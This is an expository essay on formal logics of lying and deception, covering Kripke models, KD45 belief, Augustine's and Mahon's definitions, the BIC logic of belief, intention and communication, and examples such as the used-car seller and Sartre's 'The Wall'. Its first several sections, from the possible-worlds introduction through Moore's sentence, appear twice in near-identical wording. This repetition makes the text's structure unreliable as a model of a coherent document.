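# Epistemic and Doxastic Logics of Lying and Deception

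## Belief as a logic of possible worlds

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic, from the Greek *doxa* (opinion), is the logic of belief. Both add a symbol for an agent's attitude to ordinary propositional logic, so that "the buyer believes that the seller is honest" becomes a formula with definite consequences. The modern subject grew out of work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Since about 2000, a fairly small group of logicians and computer scientists has applied these tools to dishonest speech. They have written formulas for lying, bluffing, withholding and deceiving, and modelled how a lie changes a hearer's beliefs.

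### A used car and two worlds

Agent a sells agent b a used car. Let p be the sentence "this car has never been in an accident". The car has been in one, a believes that it has, and b has no opinion either way. Later a will tell b that p.

Only p is in question, so two possible worlds are enough: w1, where p is true, and w2, the actual world, where p is false. Each agent's arrows lead from a world to every world that the agent considers possible there.

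| From | a's arrows lead to | b's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (p true) | w1 | w1 and w2 |
| w2 (p false, actual) | w2 | w1 and w2 |

A set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true in each, and a collection of arrows for each agent together make a possible-worlds model, or Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. Write B_a φ for "a believes φ". The whole account of belief rests on one rule: B_a φ is true in a world w exactly when φ is true in every world that a's arrows reach from w. In symbols,

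w ⊨ B_a φ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every v such that w R_a v,

where ⊨ means "makes true" and R_a is the collection of a's arrows.

At w2, the seller's only arrow leads back to w2, where p is false, so by the rule B_a ¬p holds, meaning she believes that the car has been in an accident. The buyer's arrows reach both worlds. Since p is false in one of them, ¬B_b p holds, and since p is true in the other, ¬B_b ¬p holds. Together, these two formulas mean that the buyer has no opinion about p. On its own, ¬B_b ¬p means that b considers p possible. This matters for lying, because a buyer who already believed that the car had been in an accident would be much harder to deceive.

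If both of a's arrows went to w2, she would still believe ¬p, but b's beliefs would be wrong. In both of the worlds he considers possible, a would believe ¬p, so b would believe that the seller herself thinks the car has crashed, and he would be unlikely to take her word. With the arrows in the table, b believes that a has an opinion about the car, B_b(B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p), but he cannot tell which opinion it is.

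### The KD45 principles

The rule for B_a works with any arrows. Logicians model particular kinds of believer by putting conditions on the arrows, and each condition corresponds to a principle about belief. The standard logic of belief is KD45, whose name combines the mostly historical labels of four principles.

| Principle | In symbols | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ) | Whoever believes an implication and its "if" part also believes its "then" part | None |
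| D | ¬B_a(φ ∧ ¬φ) | Nobody believes a contradiction | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | Whoever believes something believes that she believes it | Transitive: if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one leads from u to w |
| 5 | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | Whoever lacks a belief believes that she lacks it | Euclidean: if arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, one leads from v to w |

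The car model meets all of these conditions. D, 4 and 5 also make agents infallible about their own beliefs. Suppose a did not believe φ but believed that she did. By 5 she would also believe that she does not believe φ, and D rules out holding both beliefs. By 4, anyone who lies in these logics notices that she disbelieves what she says.

Real people do not fit this model, as philosophers have pointed out. Principle 5, negative introspection, is the most controversial because it assumes that an agent has a complete overview of her own information. Hintikka rejected it for knowledge. He accepted principle 4 for belief, but Wolfgang Lenzen objected even to that. Principle K holds in every possible-worlds model and brings a further idealisation, that agents believe everything that follows from what they believe. KD45 has remained the default because it is simple and fits the hyper-rational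 agents of computer science and game theory.

### Why the logics of lying use belief

Knowledge satisfies one more principle than belief does, called T: if a knows φ, then φ is true. T corresponds to reflexivity, the condition that every world has an arrow to itself. Hintikka took the failure of T for belief to be the difference between the two notions, as do many textbooks.

T fails when a lie succeeds. Suppose the buyer takes the seller's word. His arrows from w2 now lead only to w1, so he believes p in a world where p is false, and w2 no longer has a b-arrow to itself. A logic that requires every world to have such an arrow cannot represent his belief. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) explains that he uses belief operators because lying produces false beliefs, and logicians reserve the knowledge operator for correct ones.

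The speaker may also be mistaken. Suppose the car is sound, but a has confused its papers with those of another car and thinks it has crashed. We can model this by adding a third world u where p is true, with an arrow for a from u to w2 and arrows for b from u to w1 and w2. If u is the actual world, a falsely believes ¬p. No arrow leads into u, so neither agent considers the actual situation possible. Each agent's arrows from u reach the same worlds as their arrows from w2, so a and b have the same beliefs in both worlds, which differ only in the state of the car.

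Adding a knowledge operator to the language, with K_b φ for "b knows φ", makes deception awkward to model. Take three assumptions that all look harmless: people believe whatever they know, belief satisfies D, and knowledge satisfies 5. The deceived buyer believes that he knows the car is sound, B_b K_b p. He does not know it, because it is false. By 5 he knows that he does not know it, and therefore he believes that he does not know it. But then he believes both K_b p and its negation, which D rules out. In 1993 Frans Voorbraak derived the general result that, under these assumptions, anyone who believes that he knows something does know it. The assumptions therefore rule out victims who think they know the false thing a liar told them, as victims very often do. Van Ditmarsch does without a knowledge operator, and most of the logic of lying needs only B.

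### Beliefs about beliefs

The formula B_b B_a p, "b believes that a believes p", expresses a higher-order belief, a belief about someone's beliefs. Ordinary lying depends on such beliefs. The buyer's only evidence about the car is the seller's statement, and he comes to believe p because he supposes that she believes it and is in a position to know.

Models need more worlds to represent higher-order beliefs. With one agent and one sentence p, two worlds are generally enough, one where p is true and one where p is false. With two agents, the worlds must also differ in what the agents believe. The example of the mistaken seller required two worlds where the car is sound, one where she knows it is sound and one where she thinks it has crashed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic, no fixed finite number of worlds is enough for every higher-order formula.

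G. E. Moore observed that nobody can coherently assert "p, but I do not believe p", and medieval logicians had worked from a similar assumption. The sentence is true whenever p is true and the speaker does not believe it, but the speaker cannot consistently believe the sentence. If a believes p ∧ ¬B_a p, then she believes p, and by principle 4 she believes that she believes p. She also believes that she does not believe p, which violates principle D.

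The version that matters for lying is "p, and you do not believe p", where "you" is the hearer b. I will write it as p ∧ ¬B_b p and call it Moore's sentence.

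## Belief as a logic of possible worlds

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic, from the Greek *doxa* (opinion), is the logic of belief. Both add to ordinary propositional logic a symbol for an agent's attitude, so that "the buyer believes that the seller is honest" becomes a formula with definite consequences. The modern subject grew out of work by the philosopher G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Since about 2000, a fairly small group of logicians and computer scientists has used these logics to write formulas for lying, bluffing, withholding and deceiving, and to model how a hearer's beliefs change when someone lies to him.

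### A used car and two worlds

Agent a is selling agent b a used car. Let p be the sentence "this car has never been in an accident". The car has been in an accident, and a believes that it has, but b has no opinion. Agent a is about to tell b that p.

Only p is in question, so two possible worlds are enough: w1, where p is true, and w2, the actual world, where p is false. For each agent, arrows lead from each world to every world that the agent considers possible there.

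| From | a's arrows lead to | b's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (p true) | w1 | w1 and w2 |
| w2 (p false, actual) | w2 | w1 and w2 |

A set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true in each, and a collection of arrows for each agent together make a possible-worlds model, or Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. Write B_a φ for "a believes φ". One rule fixes its meaning: B_a φ is true in a world w exactly when φ is true in every world that a's arrows reach from w. In symbols,

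w ⊨ B_a φ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every v such that w R_a v,

where ⊨ means "makes true" and R_a is the collection of a's arrows.

By the rule, the seller's only arrow from w2 leads back to w2, where p is false, so B_a ¬p holds at w2 and she believes that the car has been in an accident. The buyer's arrows from w2 reach both worlds. In one p is false, so ¬B_b p holds, and in the other p is true, so ¬B_b ¬p holds. Together, the two formulas mean that he has no opinion about p. The second formula on its own means that b considers p possible, which matters for lying because a buyer already convinced that the car had been in an accident would be much harder to deceive.

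With the arrows in the table, b believes that a has an opinion about the car, B_b(B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p), but he cannot tell which. Sending both of a's arrows to w2 would still represent her belief in ¬p, but it would get b's beliefs wrong. In both of the worlds he considers possible, a would believe ¬p, so b would believe that the seller herself thinks the car has crashed and would be unlikely to take her word.

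### The KD45 principles

The rule for B_a works with any arrows. Logicians model particular kinds of believer by putting conditions on the arrows, and each condition corresponds to a principle about belief. The standard choice for belief is the logic KD45, whose name combines the labels of four principles.

| Principle | In symbols | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ) | Whoever believes an implication and its "if" part also believes its "then" part | None |
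| D | ¬B_a(φ ∧ ¬φ) | Nobody believes a contradiction | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | Whoever believes something believes that she believes it | Transitive: if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one leads from u to w |
| 5 | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | Whoever lacks a belief believes that she lacks it | Euclidean: if arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, one leads from v to w |

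The car model meets all of these conditions. Together, D and 5 prevent an agent from believing that she has a belief she lacks. If a did not believe φ but believed that she did, then by 5 she would also believe that she does not believe φ, and D rules out holding both beliefs. With 4 added, a speaker in these logics always has accurate beliefs about what she believes, so a liar always believes that she disbelieves what she says.

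Philosophers have pointed out that real people do not satisfy these principles. Principle 5, negative introspection, is the most controversial, since it requires an agent to have a complete overview of her own information. Hintikka rejected it for knowledge. He accepted principle 4 for belief, but Wolfgang Lenzen objected even to that. Principle K, which holds in every possible-worlds model, adds the idealisation that agents believe everything that follows from what they believe. These idealisations suit the hyper-rational agents of computer science and game theory fairly well, and KD45 remains the usual choice.

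### Why the logics of lying use belief

Knowledge also satisfies the principle T: if a knows φ, then φ is true. T corresponds to reflexivity, which means that every world has an arrow to itself. Belief does not satisfy T, and Hintikka took this to be what separates it from knowledge.

A successful lie about the car makes T fail. If the buyer believes the seller, his arrows from w2 lead only to w1, so he believes p in a world where p is false, and w2 no longer has a b-arrow to itself. A logic that requires every world to have such an arrow cannot represent his belief. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) uses belief operators because lying produces false beliefs, and logicians reserve the knowledge operator for correct ones.

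The speaker may also be wrong. For example, the car may be sound, but a thinks it has crashed after mixing up its papers with another car's. We can model this by adding a third world u where p is true, with an arrow for a from u to w2 and arrows for b from u to w1 and w2. If u is the actual world, a wrongly believes ¬p. No arrow leads into u, so neither agent considers the actual situation possible. Each agent's arrows from u reach the same worlds as their arrows from w2, so a and b have the same beliefs in u as in w2, and the two worlds differ only in the state of the car.

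Adding a knowledge operator to a logic of belief, with K_b φ for "b knows φ", makes deception harder to model under three assumptions that look harmless: people believe whatever they know, belief satisfies D, and knowledge satisfies 5. Suppose a deceived buyer believes that he knows the car is sound, B_b K_b p. He does not know it, because it is false. By 5 he knows that he does not know it, and therefore he believes that he does not know it. But then he believes both K_b p and its negation, which D rules out. In 1993 Voorbraak derived the general result that, under these assumptions, anyone who believes that he knows something does know it. Victims of lies very often think that they know what the liar told them, and such a logic cannot represent them. Van Ditmarsch's logic avoids the problem because it has no knowledge operator.

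### Beliefs about beliefs

The formula B_b B_a p, "b believes that a believes p", expresses a higher-order belief, a belief about someone's beliefs. Ordinary lying depends on such beliefs. The buyer's only evidence about the car is the seller's statement, and he comes to believe p because he thinks she believes it and has had the car long enough to know.

Models need more worlds to represent higher-order beliefs. For one agent and one sentence p, a world where p is true and a world where p is false are generally enough, but with two agents the worlds must also differ in what the agents believe. The example of the mistaken seller required two worlds with a sound car, one where she believes it is sound and one where she believes it has crashed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic points out that for any fixed finite number of worlds, some higher-order formula needs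 more.

G. E. Moore observed that nobody can coherently assert "p, but I do not believe p", even though a sentence of this form is true of anyone who is ignorant of some fact. The sentence can be true, but the speaker cannot consistently believe it. If a believes p ∧ ¬B_a p, then she believes p, and by principle 4 she believes that she believes p. She also believes that she does not believe p, and D rules out holding both of these beliefs.

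The version about the hearer, "p, and you do not believe p" (p ∧ ¬B_b p), matters more for lying. Logicians also call this Moore's sentence. The seller can consistently believe that the car is sound and that the buyer doubts it. The buyer cannot believe the sentence, by the same derivation with b in place of a. But hearing it may lead him to believe p, which makes its second half false. Van Ditmarsch gives an example in which a liar exploits this. It is not raining in Seville, the hearer has no idea about the weather there, and the liar says "You don't know that it is raining in Seville!" The lie has worked if the hearer now believes that it is raining, even though he cannot believe the whole sentence. So "b believes what a said" is a good test of success for a lie about a car, but not for lies in general.

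### Augustine and the four conditions

The philosophical argument over the definition of lying is much older than the logic. In *On Lying*, which a translator's note in the IntraText Library dates to about 395, Augustine holds that a man lies "who has one thing in his mind and utters another in words", and that the liar's fault is "the desire of deceiving in the uttering of his mind". Van Ditmarsch remarks that almost any analysis of lying starts by quoting Augustine, as his own does.

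The remark about mind and words sets a condition only on the speaker's beliefs. Augustine says explicitly that a person can say something true and still lie, if she thinks it false. The seller who mixed up the papers is such a person. Her beliefs in u are the same as in w2, so if she lies in w2, she lies in u. Augustine also points out that a hearer who trusts such a speaker is still wrong about what she thinks. Here the hearer is right about the car, but B_b B_a p is true while B_a p is false.

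Augustine was less sure whether lying requires a desire to deceive. He imagines a man who knows that there are robbers on a certain road and wants to protect a traveller who distrusts him. The man says that the road has no robbers, expecting the traveller to believe the opposite and stay away. A second man, whom the traveller distrusts just as much, truthfully says that there are robbers, so that the traveller will take the road and run into them. Augustine considers several definitions of lying. If it is willingly saying something false, the first man lied. If it is saying anything with the will to deceive, the second man did. If any will to falsehood is enough, both did, and if a lie must be a falsehood told in order to deceive, neither did. Augustine doesn't choose among these definitions, and recommends saying what one believes and wanting people to believe it.

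Neither man lied under the traditional definition of lying. James Edwin Mahon's survey of the debate, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), breaks this definition into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

On this account, a statement needs conventional signs, usually words, though a nod or Morse code will do. A seller who resprays a dented door and says nothing about it has therefore not lied. Van Ditmarsch objects that one can lie by failing to act when everybody knows the rules. In a game that requires children with muddy foreheads to step forward, a child who knows her forehead is muddy lies by standing still. The two views are closer than they look, because Mahon also counts silence as a statement when people have agreed on it as a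 signal. He cites a 1987 Californian case in which the court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand in response to questions as a negative answer and as perjury.

Mahon illustrates the condition that the speaker believes her statement false with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery to look for a comrade who, he thinks, is hiding elsewhere. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man was. The addressee condition excludes a speaker who gives an accomplice a false meeting time over the telephone to deceive the FBI agents listening in, because he is not speaking to the agents. The intention condition normally excludes jokes, novels and irony. It does not require the deception to succeed, so a child who says that she has no homework has lied even if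 nobody believes her.

Philosophers have disputed every one of these conditions, most of all the intention to deceive. Mahon describes a witness who gives false testimony because he fears the defendant, without intending anyone in the courtroom to believe it. Many philosophers now say that he lies, and so that lying does not require an intention to deceive, but others still hold that it does. If he is lying, the traditional definition must drop or at least change this condition, because a formula that includes it will wrongly imply that he is not.

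### What a liar is, and what a lie does

Logicians have taken this material in two directions. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, translate Mahon's conditions into a logic with operators for belief, intention and communication, and use it to define what a liar is. Their work is static, in that a formula describes the speaker's state of mind and her act of communicating within a single model. They keep the intention to deceive as a condition, mentioning in a footnote that some philosophers reject it. They deliberately leave out how the hearer's beliefs change, arguing that a speaker's sincerity depends only on her own beliefs and intentions.

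Van Ditmarsch treats a lie dynamically, as an operation that turns one model into another. It starts from a model where B_a ¬p holds and ideally ends in one where B_a ¬p still holds and B_b p does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes this general approach as a shift from truth in one model to truth across transformations of models. One can then calculate the effect of an announcement, and of the next one, instead of building the results into the model beforehand. Van Ditmarsch thought it strange that an earlier modal logic of lying had not worked this way, given how Moore's sentence behaves when someone announces it.

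To do this, he gives up the intention condition. He starts from Augustine's definition, which includes the desire to deceive, and then sets intentions aside, much as theorists of belief revision study how an agent absorbs new information and ignore why she accepted it. He requires only that the speaker believe p is false, B_a ¬p. If a seller says "never been in an accident" with a wink, standing beside a car with no front bumper, she meets that requirement just as she would if she meant b to believe her.

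## What a speaker must believe and intend in order to lie

A logic has to express what a speaker intends in order to distinguish a seller who winks from one who means b to believe her. Sakama and colleagues built such a logic, called BIC for belief, intention and communication.

### Three operators and the axioms between them

BIC keeps the operator B_a with its KD45 principles and adds two more operators. I_a φ means that a intends φ, in the sense that she is trying to bring it about now rather than planning it for later. C_ab φ means that a communicates φ to b, in words or by any other method. Like belief, both are interpreted using arrows between worlds. I_a φ is true in a world when φ is true in every world compatible with a's intentions there, and C_ab φ is true when φ is true in every world compatible with what a is communicating to b.

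These new arrows only have to be serial, so K and D hold for intention and communication. D means that nobody intends a contradiction or tells b, at the same moment, both that the car is sound and that it isn't. K means that a seller who communicates "one owner and no accidents" also communicates each of the two claims.

Six "bridge axioms" connect the operators:

| Axioms | In words |
|---|---|
| I_a φ → B_a I_a φ and ¬I_a φ → B_a ¬I_a φ | Agent a has accurate beliefs about what she intends |
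| C_ab φ → B_a C_ab φ and ¬C_ab φ → B_a ¬C_ab φ | Agent a has accurate beliefs about what she is communicating to b |
| C_ab φ → I_a C_ab φ and ¬C_ab φ → I_a ¬C_ab φ | Whatever a communicates, she intends to communicate, and whatever she does not communicate, she intends not to |

Accurate beliefs about one's own intentions fit naturally with KD45, but the axioms about communication are stronger than they look. Suppose a tries to tell b by telephone that the car is sound, but the line has gone dead. Then ¬C_ab p holds, and by the axiom a believes that she is not communicating p to b. Real callers can talk into a dead line for some time without noticing. Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that someone could lie to a waxed dummy that she took for a person, and BIC rules out that mistake too.

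The last pair of axioms implies that whenever a speaker doesn't say something, she intends not to say it. If a seller never mentions the spare tyre because it never crossed her mind, then in BIC she intends not to mention it. This isn't a problem for a definition of lying, which concerns what she did say.

### From sincerity to lying

A speaker a communicates a sentence σ to a hearer b sincerely when she believes it (C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ). Sakama and colleagues call the communication intentional when she also intends b to believe σ (I_a B_b σ). A seller who has never heard about the accident can sincerely tell b that there wasn't one. Nobody can sincerely communicate Moore's "p, but I do not believe p".

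To get from intentional sincere communication to a lie, change the speaker's belief:

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

C_ab σ covers two of the four traditional conditions, that the speaker makes a statement and that she addresses it to someone. The other two are that she believes the statement is false (B_a ¬σ) and that she intends the addressee to believe it (I_a B_b σ). The winking seller does not intend b to believe p (I_a B_b p), so she is not lying. Whether the formula holds does not depend on the actual state of the car or on whether b believes her.

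LIE also doesn't require the speaker to intend that the hearer believe p because of her statement. In Don Fallis's wording of the traditional analysis, which Pepp quotes in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, the speaker intends the hearer to believe p on the basis of her saying p. Suppose the seller says p but expects b to ignore her words entirely, and relies on a forged inspection report to convince him. She satisfies LIE but not Fallis's condition.

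Sakama and colleagues take from Mahon a case that the formula misses. A crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and the agent doesn't suspect that the boss knows. The boss tells him, "There are no informants in my organisation." He cannot intend the agent to believe this, since the agent is himself an informant. He intends the agent to believe that the boss believes it. For such speakers there is a variant, a lie about truthfulness:

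LIE^B_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ

Mahon's broader definition, which they also adopt, requires either intention or both.

The claim that the boss cannot intend B_b σ rests on the principle that nobody intends what they believe to be impossible, which BIC does not contain. The axioms leave I_a B_b σ and B_a B_b ¬σ consistent with each other, as a model with two worlds shows. In the actual world b believes ¬σ, and in the other b believes σ. Agent a's belief arrow leads to the actual world, and a's intention arrow leads to the other. Anyone who classifies the boss with BIC therefore has to stipulate that he lacks the intention to convince, since this doesn't follow from his knowing that the agent knows better.

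The two kinds of lie are more similar than they look from their formulas. Speech-act theorists often assume that asserting σ also expresses a belief in σ, or C_ab σ → C_ab B_a σ. On that assumption, the boss communicates B_a σ. He believes ¬σ, so by D he does not believe σ, and by 5 he believes that he does not. He also intends the agent to believe B_a σ. He therefore satisfies all three parts of LIE_ab(B_a σ), which is an ordinary lie about what he believes.

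Some speakers intend only to convince. In Newey's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah wants Andrew to believe, falsely, that Kraft is about to bid for Cadbury, so that he will buy Cadbury shares. Andrew distrusts her, so she gets Charlie, whom he trusts, to tell him that the bid is coming and that Sarah thinks it isn't. Then she tells Andrew that the bid is coming. She wants him to think that she is trying to deceive him but has her facts wrong. She satisfies LIE but not LIE^B. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition does not count her as lying, because it treats lying as a breach of faith and she has not asked Andrew to put faith in her.

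Sakama and colleagues discuss an earlier definition by O'Neill, who defined a lie as C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ, with no separate condition for intention because C already includes it. In his logic, a communicates σ to b when they have a common belief that a intends to communicate σ to b and intends b to believe that she believes σ. (A common belief is one that both hold, both believe that both hold, and so on.) O'Neill's liar therefore intends b to think, wrongly, that she is being truthful. Unlike LIE^B, his definition also requires b to recognise what a is trying to make him think.

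In *Logical Definitions of Lying*, Sakama (2011) used a logic of belief and intention to formalize twelve definitions of lying that Mahon had collected from the philosophical literature, and asked which has the best logical and empirical support. The later paper on BIC keeps the two that Mahon thought best.

### What follows from the definition

The definition implies that adding a lie to a true statement makes the whole statement a lie, a consequence one can check against ordinary judgement. Suppose the seller tells b, truly, that the car has had one owner (q), intending him to believe it, and also lies that it has never been in an accident (p). She communicates q ∧ p. She believes ¬p, and therefore believes ¬(q ∧ p). She intends b to believe each part, and therefore to believe both together. These are the conditions for LIE_ab(q ∧ p).

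A speaker can lie about a conjunction without lying about each of its parts. A job applicant who claims to be good at typing and technical writing, but knows she is good only at typing, lies about the conjunction but not about the typing. A speaker can also lie about a conjunction without lying about either part. Suppose a car seller remembers that either the engine or the gearbox was replaced, but not which, and says that both are original. She believes the conjunction is false but has no belief about either part, so asserting either part alone would not be a lie.

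Liars also believe that they are lying: LIE_ab(σ) → B_a LIE_ab(σ). This follows from principle 4 for the belief that ¬σ, and from the bridge axioms for the intention and the communication. The converse also holds, so in BIC a person is lying exactly when she believes she is. If a were not communicating σ, she would believe that she was not, and by D she could not also believe that she was. The same reasoning applies to her belief and her intention. The equivalence seems right for belief and intention, but for communication it depends on the axiom that gives the wrong result for the dead telephone line.

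The speaker and the hearer can be the same agent, as when someone keeps a diary. To test lying to oneself, Sakama and colleagues add an assumption they call rational balance:

RB_a(σ) = B_a σ → ¬I_a ¬B_a σ

Rational balance means that nobody who believes σ intends to stop believing it. Suppose agent a lies to herself about σ. She believes ¬σ and intends to believe σ. Believing σ rules out believing ¬σ, so she also intends not to believe ¬σ. But since she believes ¬σ, rational balance implies that she has no such intention. So a rationally balanced agent cannot lie to herself, whether about σ or about her own truthfulness.

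The proof depends on the added assumption, because without it BIC permits LIE_aa(σ). The philosopher Raphael Demos held that some people deceive themselves, which he described as persuading oneself to believe what one knows is not so. Anyone who accepts his view should conclude that these people are not rationally balanced, and the proof gives no reason to think they are.

### Lying for a purpose

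People usually lie to get something. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*, had already sorted lies by the intention behind them, into offensive and defensive or deductive and abductive ones. BIC has a formula for a lie σ with an objective φ, where φ is what the speaker ultimately wants the hearer to believe:

O-LIE_ab(σ, φ) = I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

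Let φ be "this car is worth the asking price". The seller intends the buyer, b, to believe φ and does not believe that he already does. She believes he accepts that the car is worth the price if it has never been in an accident. So she tells him it has never been in one, which she believes is false.

The formula no longer requires the speaker to intend that b believe σ itself. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She doesn't much care whether he believes that she is cooking, as long as he believes that she can't talk. When σ and φ are the same sentence, the formula reduces to an ordinary lie by someone who does not think the hearer already believes that sentence.

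O-LIE implies that a does not yet believe that b believes σ. If she did, she would also believe that b believes φ, because she believes that b believes σ → φ and that b, like every agent in BIC, draws the consequence. This would contradict ¬B_a B_b φ. O-LIE therefore describes the liar's state before she thinks the lie has worked. A seller who thinks b is convinced as she speaks does not satisfy it. Nor does a seller who lies to stop b from changing his mind about the price, because she thinks that he already believes φ. LIE, by contrast, allows a to believe already that b believes σ or φ.

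The conditional in B_b(σ → φ) causes a worse problem. The formula is meant to express that σ would lead b to φ, but in ordinary propositional logic σ → φ is true whenever σ is false. If b believes ¬σ, he therefore believes σ → φ for every φ. Suppose the seller tells b that the car once belonged to the Pope. She is certain that he thinks this is nonsense, and she would also like him to think the price fair. She satisfies every part of O-LIE, with the fair price as her objective, although she sees no connection between the Pope and the price. Adding ¬B_a B_b ¬σ, that she does not think b disbelieves σ, would exclude her.

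### Lies that happen to be true

Pablo Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's *The Wall*, communicates σ, "Ramon Gris is in the cemetery", believes ¬σ and intends his guards to believe σ. Under LIE he has therefore lied, even though σ is true. *The Logic Of Lying* (*Sorites*, 2006) defends the same verdict on the grounds that a lie misrepresents the speaker's belief, so it is guaranteed to be false only when that belief is true.

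Others, including the *Oxford English Dictionary* and the philosopher Thomas Carson, make falsity part of the definition of lying, although Carson is prepared to drop this condition. In BIC, one could add ¬σ to the definition. Pablo would then mistakenly believe that he was lying. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a lie must conflict only with the speaker's beliefs or also with the truth, and no axiom can settle that question.

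Defining lies through knowledge does worse with mistaken speakers. Tzouvaras (1998), in *Logic of Knowledge and Utterance and the Liar*, used an operator K for knowledge and an operator U for uttering. He offered three definitions. Applied to someone who utters ψ, they are:

- she does not know that ψ is true;
- she knows that ψ is false;
- she knows neither that ψ is true nor that it is false.

The seller who mixed up the papers says that a sound car is sound while believing it has crashed. An honest seller might say that a crashed car is sound because nobody told her about the crash. Neither knows whether her statement is true. Two of the definitions make both of them liars and the other makes neither a liar, so none distinguishes someone trying to deceive from someone making an honest mistake. Belief does distinguish them, since only the first seller believes that her statement is false.

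Tzouvaras studied the paradox of the person who says "I am lying". If lying means saying something one does not know, the sentence amounts to "I do not know this". If it were false, the speaker would know it, which would make it true. So the sentence is true and the speaker does not know it, which is odd but consistent.

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, programmed *The Wall* in Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds every set of conclusions that the rules permit. They keep one list of facts for Pablo, on which Ramon is at his family's house, and another for the world, on which he is at the cemetery. A statement is dishonest if its content is missing from the speaker's list, and false if it is missing from the world's. In their stylised version, Pablo first answers "Madrid", which is dishonest and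 false (an "objective lie"), and then "the cemetery", which is dishonest and true (an "erroneous lie").

With two lists, they can compute consequences twice. Under their causal rules, the guards search any place they find credible and kill Ramon if he is there. Applying the rules to Pablo's list gives what he expects to happen, and applying them to the world's list gives what does happen. If a killing scores −4 and other harm −3, Pablo's best choice given his expectations is to say that Ramon is in Madrid and escape while the guards are away. Judged by actual results, the Madrid lie is permissible and the cemetery lie is not. A Kantian ban on dishonesty forbids both lies. Benjamin Constant argued against Kant that a murderer has no right to the truth, and a rule based on his view permits both.

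Icard and colleagues describe a lie as a dishonest utterance meant to deceive, but, as they acknowledge, their rules only compare content with belief. This definition of dishonesty is weaker than LIE. The rules have no operator for intention and no beliefs about beliefs. They cannot represent the crime boss's particular aim, so they classify him as an ordinary objective liar. They also classify a speaker with no opinion as dishonest, because the program treats whatever is missing from her list of beliefs as something she thinks false. These limits matter little for the question Icard and colleagues ask, which is whether Pablo's lies were permissible.

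### Lies that nobody is meant to believe

Another of Carson's examples, similar to that of the frightened witness, is a student who has cheated in an exam. The dean knows this but punishes only students who admit to cheating, so the student says that he did not cheat. He does not intend to convince the dean, and may even enjoy the dean's knowing. Roy Sorensen calls such cases bald-faced lies. In one of his examples, a maestro's servant tells an unwanted caller that he is only dusting the piano keys, though the caller can hear piano music over the phone.

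The student satisfies C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ. He does not intend the dean to believe σ, or to believe that he believes it. So he does not lie in either of BIC's senses, but he isn't sincere either. His statement is not bullshit, since he has a definite belief, and he is not withholding anything that he wants the dean not to believe. None of BIC's categories of dishonesty covers his statement, which looks like a gap even if one agrees that it isn't a lie.

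Deleting the intention clause would make the student a liar, but it would let the winking seller back in, along with comedians and actors. Philosophers who reject the clause put something else in its place:

- Carson requires that the speaker warrant the truth of what she says, which means promising or guaranteeing it, explicitly or not. Sakama and colleagues say that BIC cannot represent promises or obligations, so it has no formula for this.
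- Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. An assertion, for him, must at least be believable to someone with nothing else to go on. Carson complains that Sorensen never fully defines assertion, and without a definition it is hard to say why the winking seller isn't making one.
- Fallis first required the speaker to believe that the norm "do not say what you believe to be false" is in force. Mark Antony's "Brutus is an honorable man" was a counterexample, since the norm was in force and Antony was being ironic. One of Fallis's revised versions requires that the speaker intend to communicate something false by communicating what she says.

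In BIC, the bridge axiom C_ab σ → I_a C_ab σ implies that anyone who communicates a sentence she believes false also intends to communicate it. Fallis's revised condition therefore adds nothing to C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ, and which cases the formula covers depends on what counts as communicating. Fallis says that a guilty man who denies the crime wants his words understood and accepted for the purposes of the conversation, even if he expects nobody to believe them, whereas Antony does not. If C_ab required that intention, the formula would include the student and exclude Antony. But BIC takes C_ab as given, for any way of informing someone, so whoever applies the logic has to decide these cases before writing the formula.

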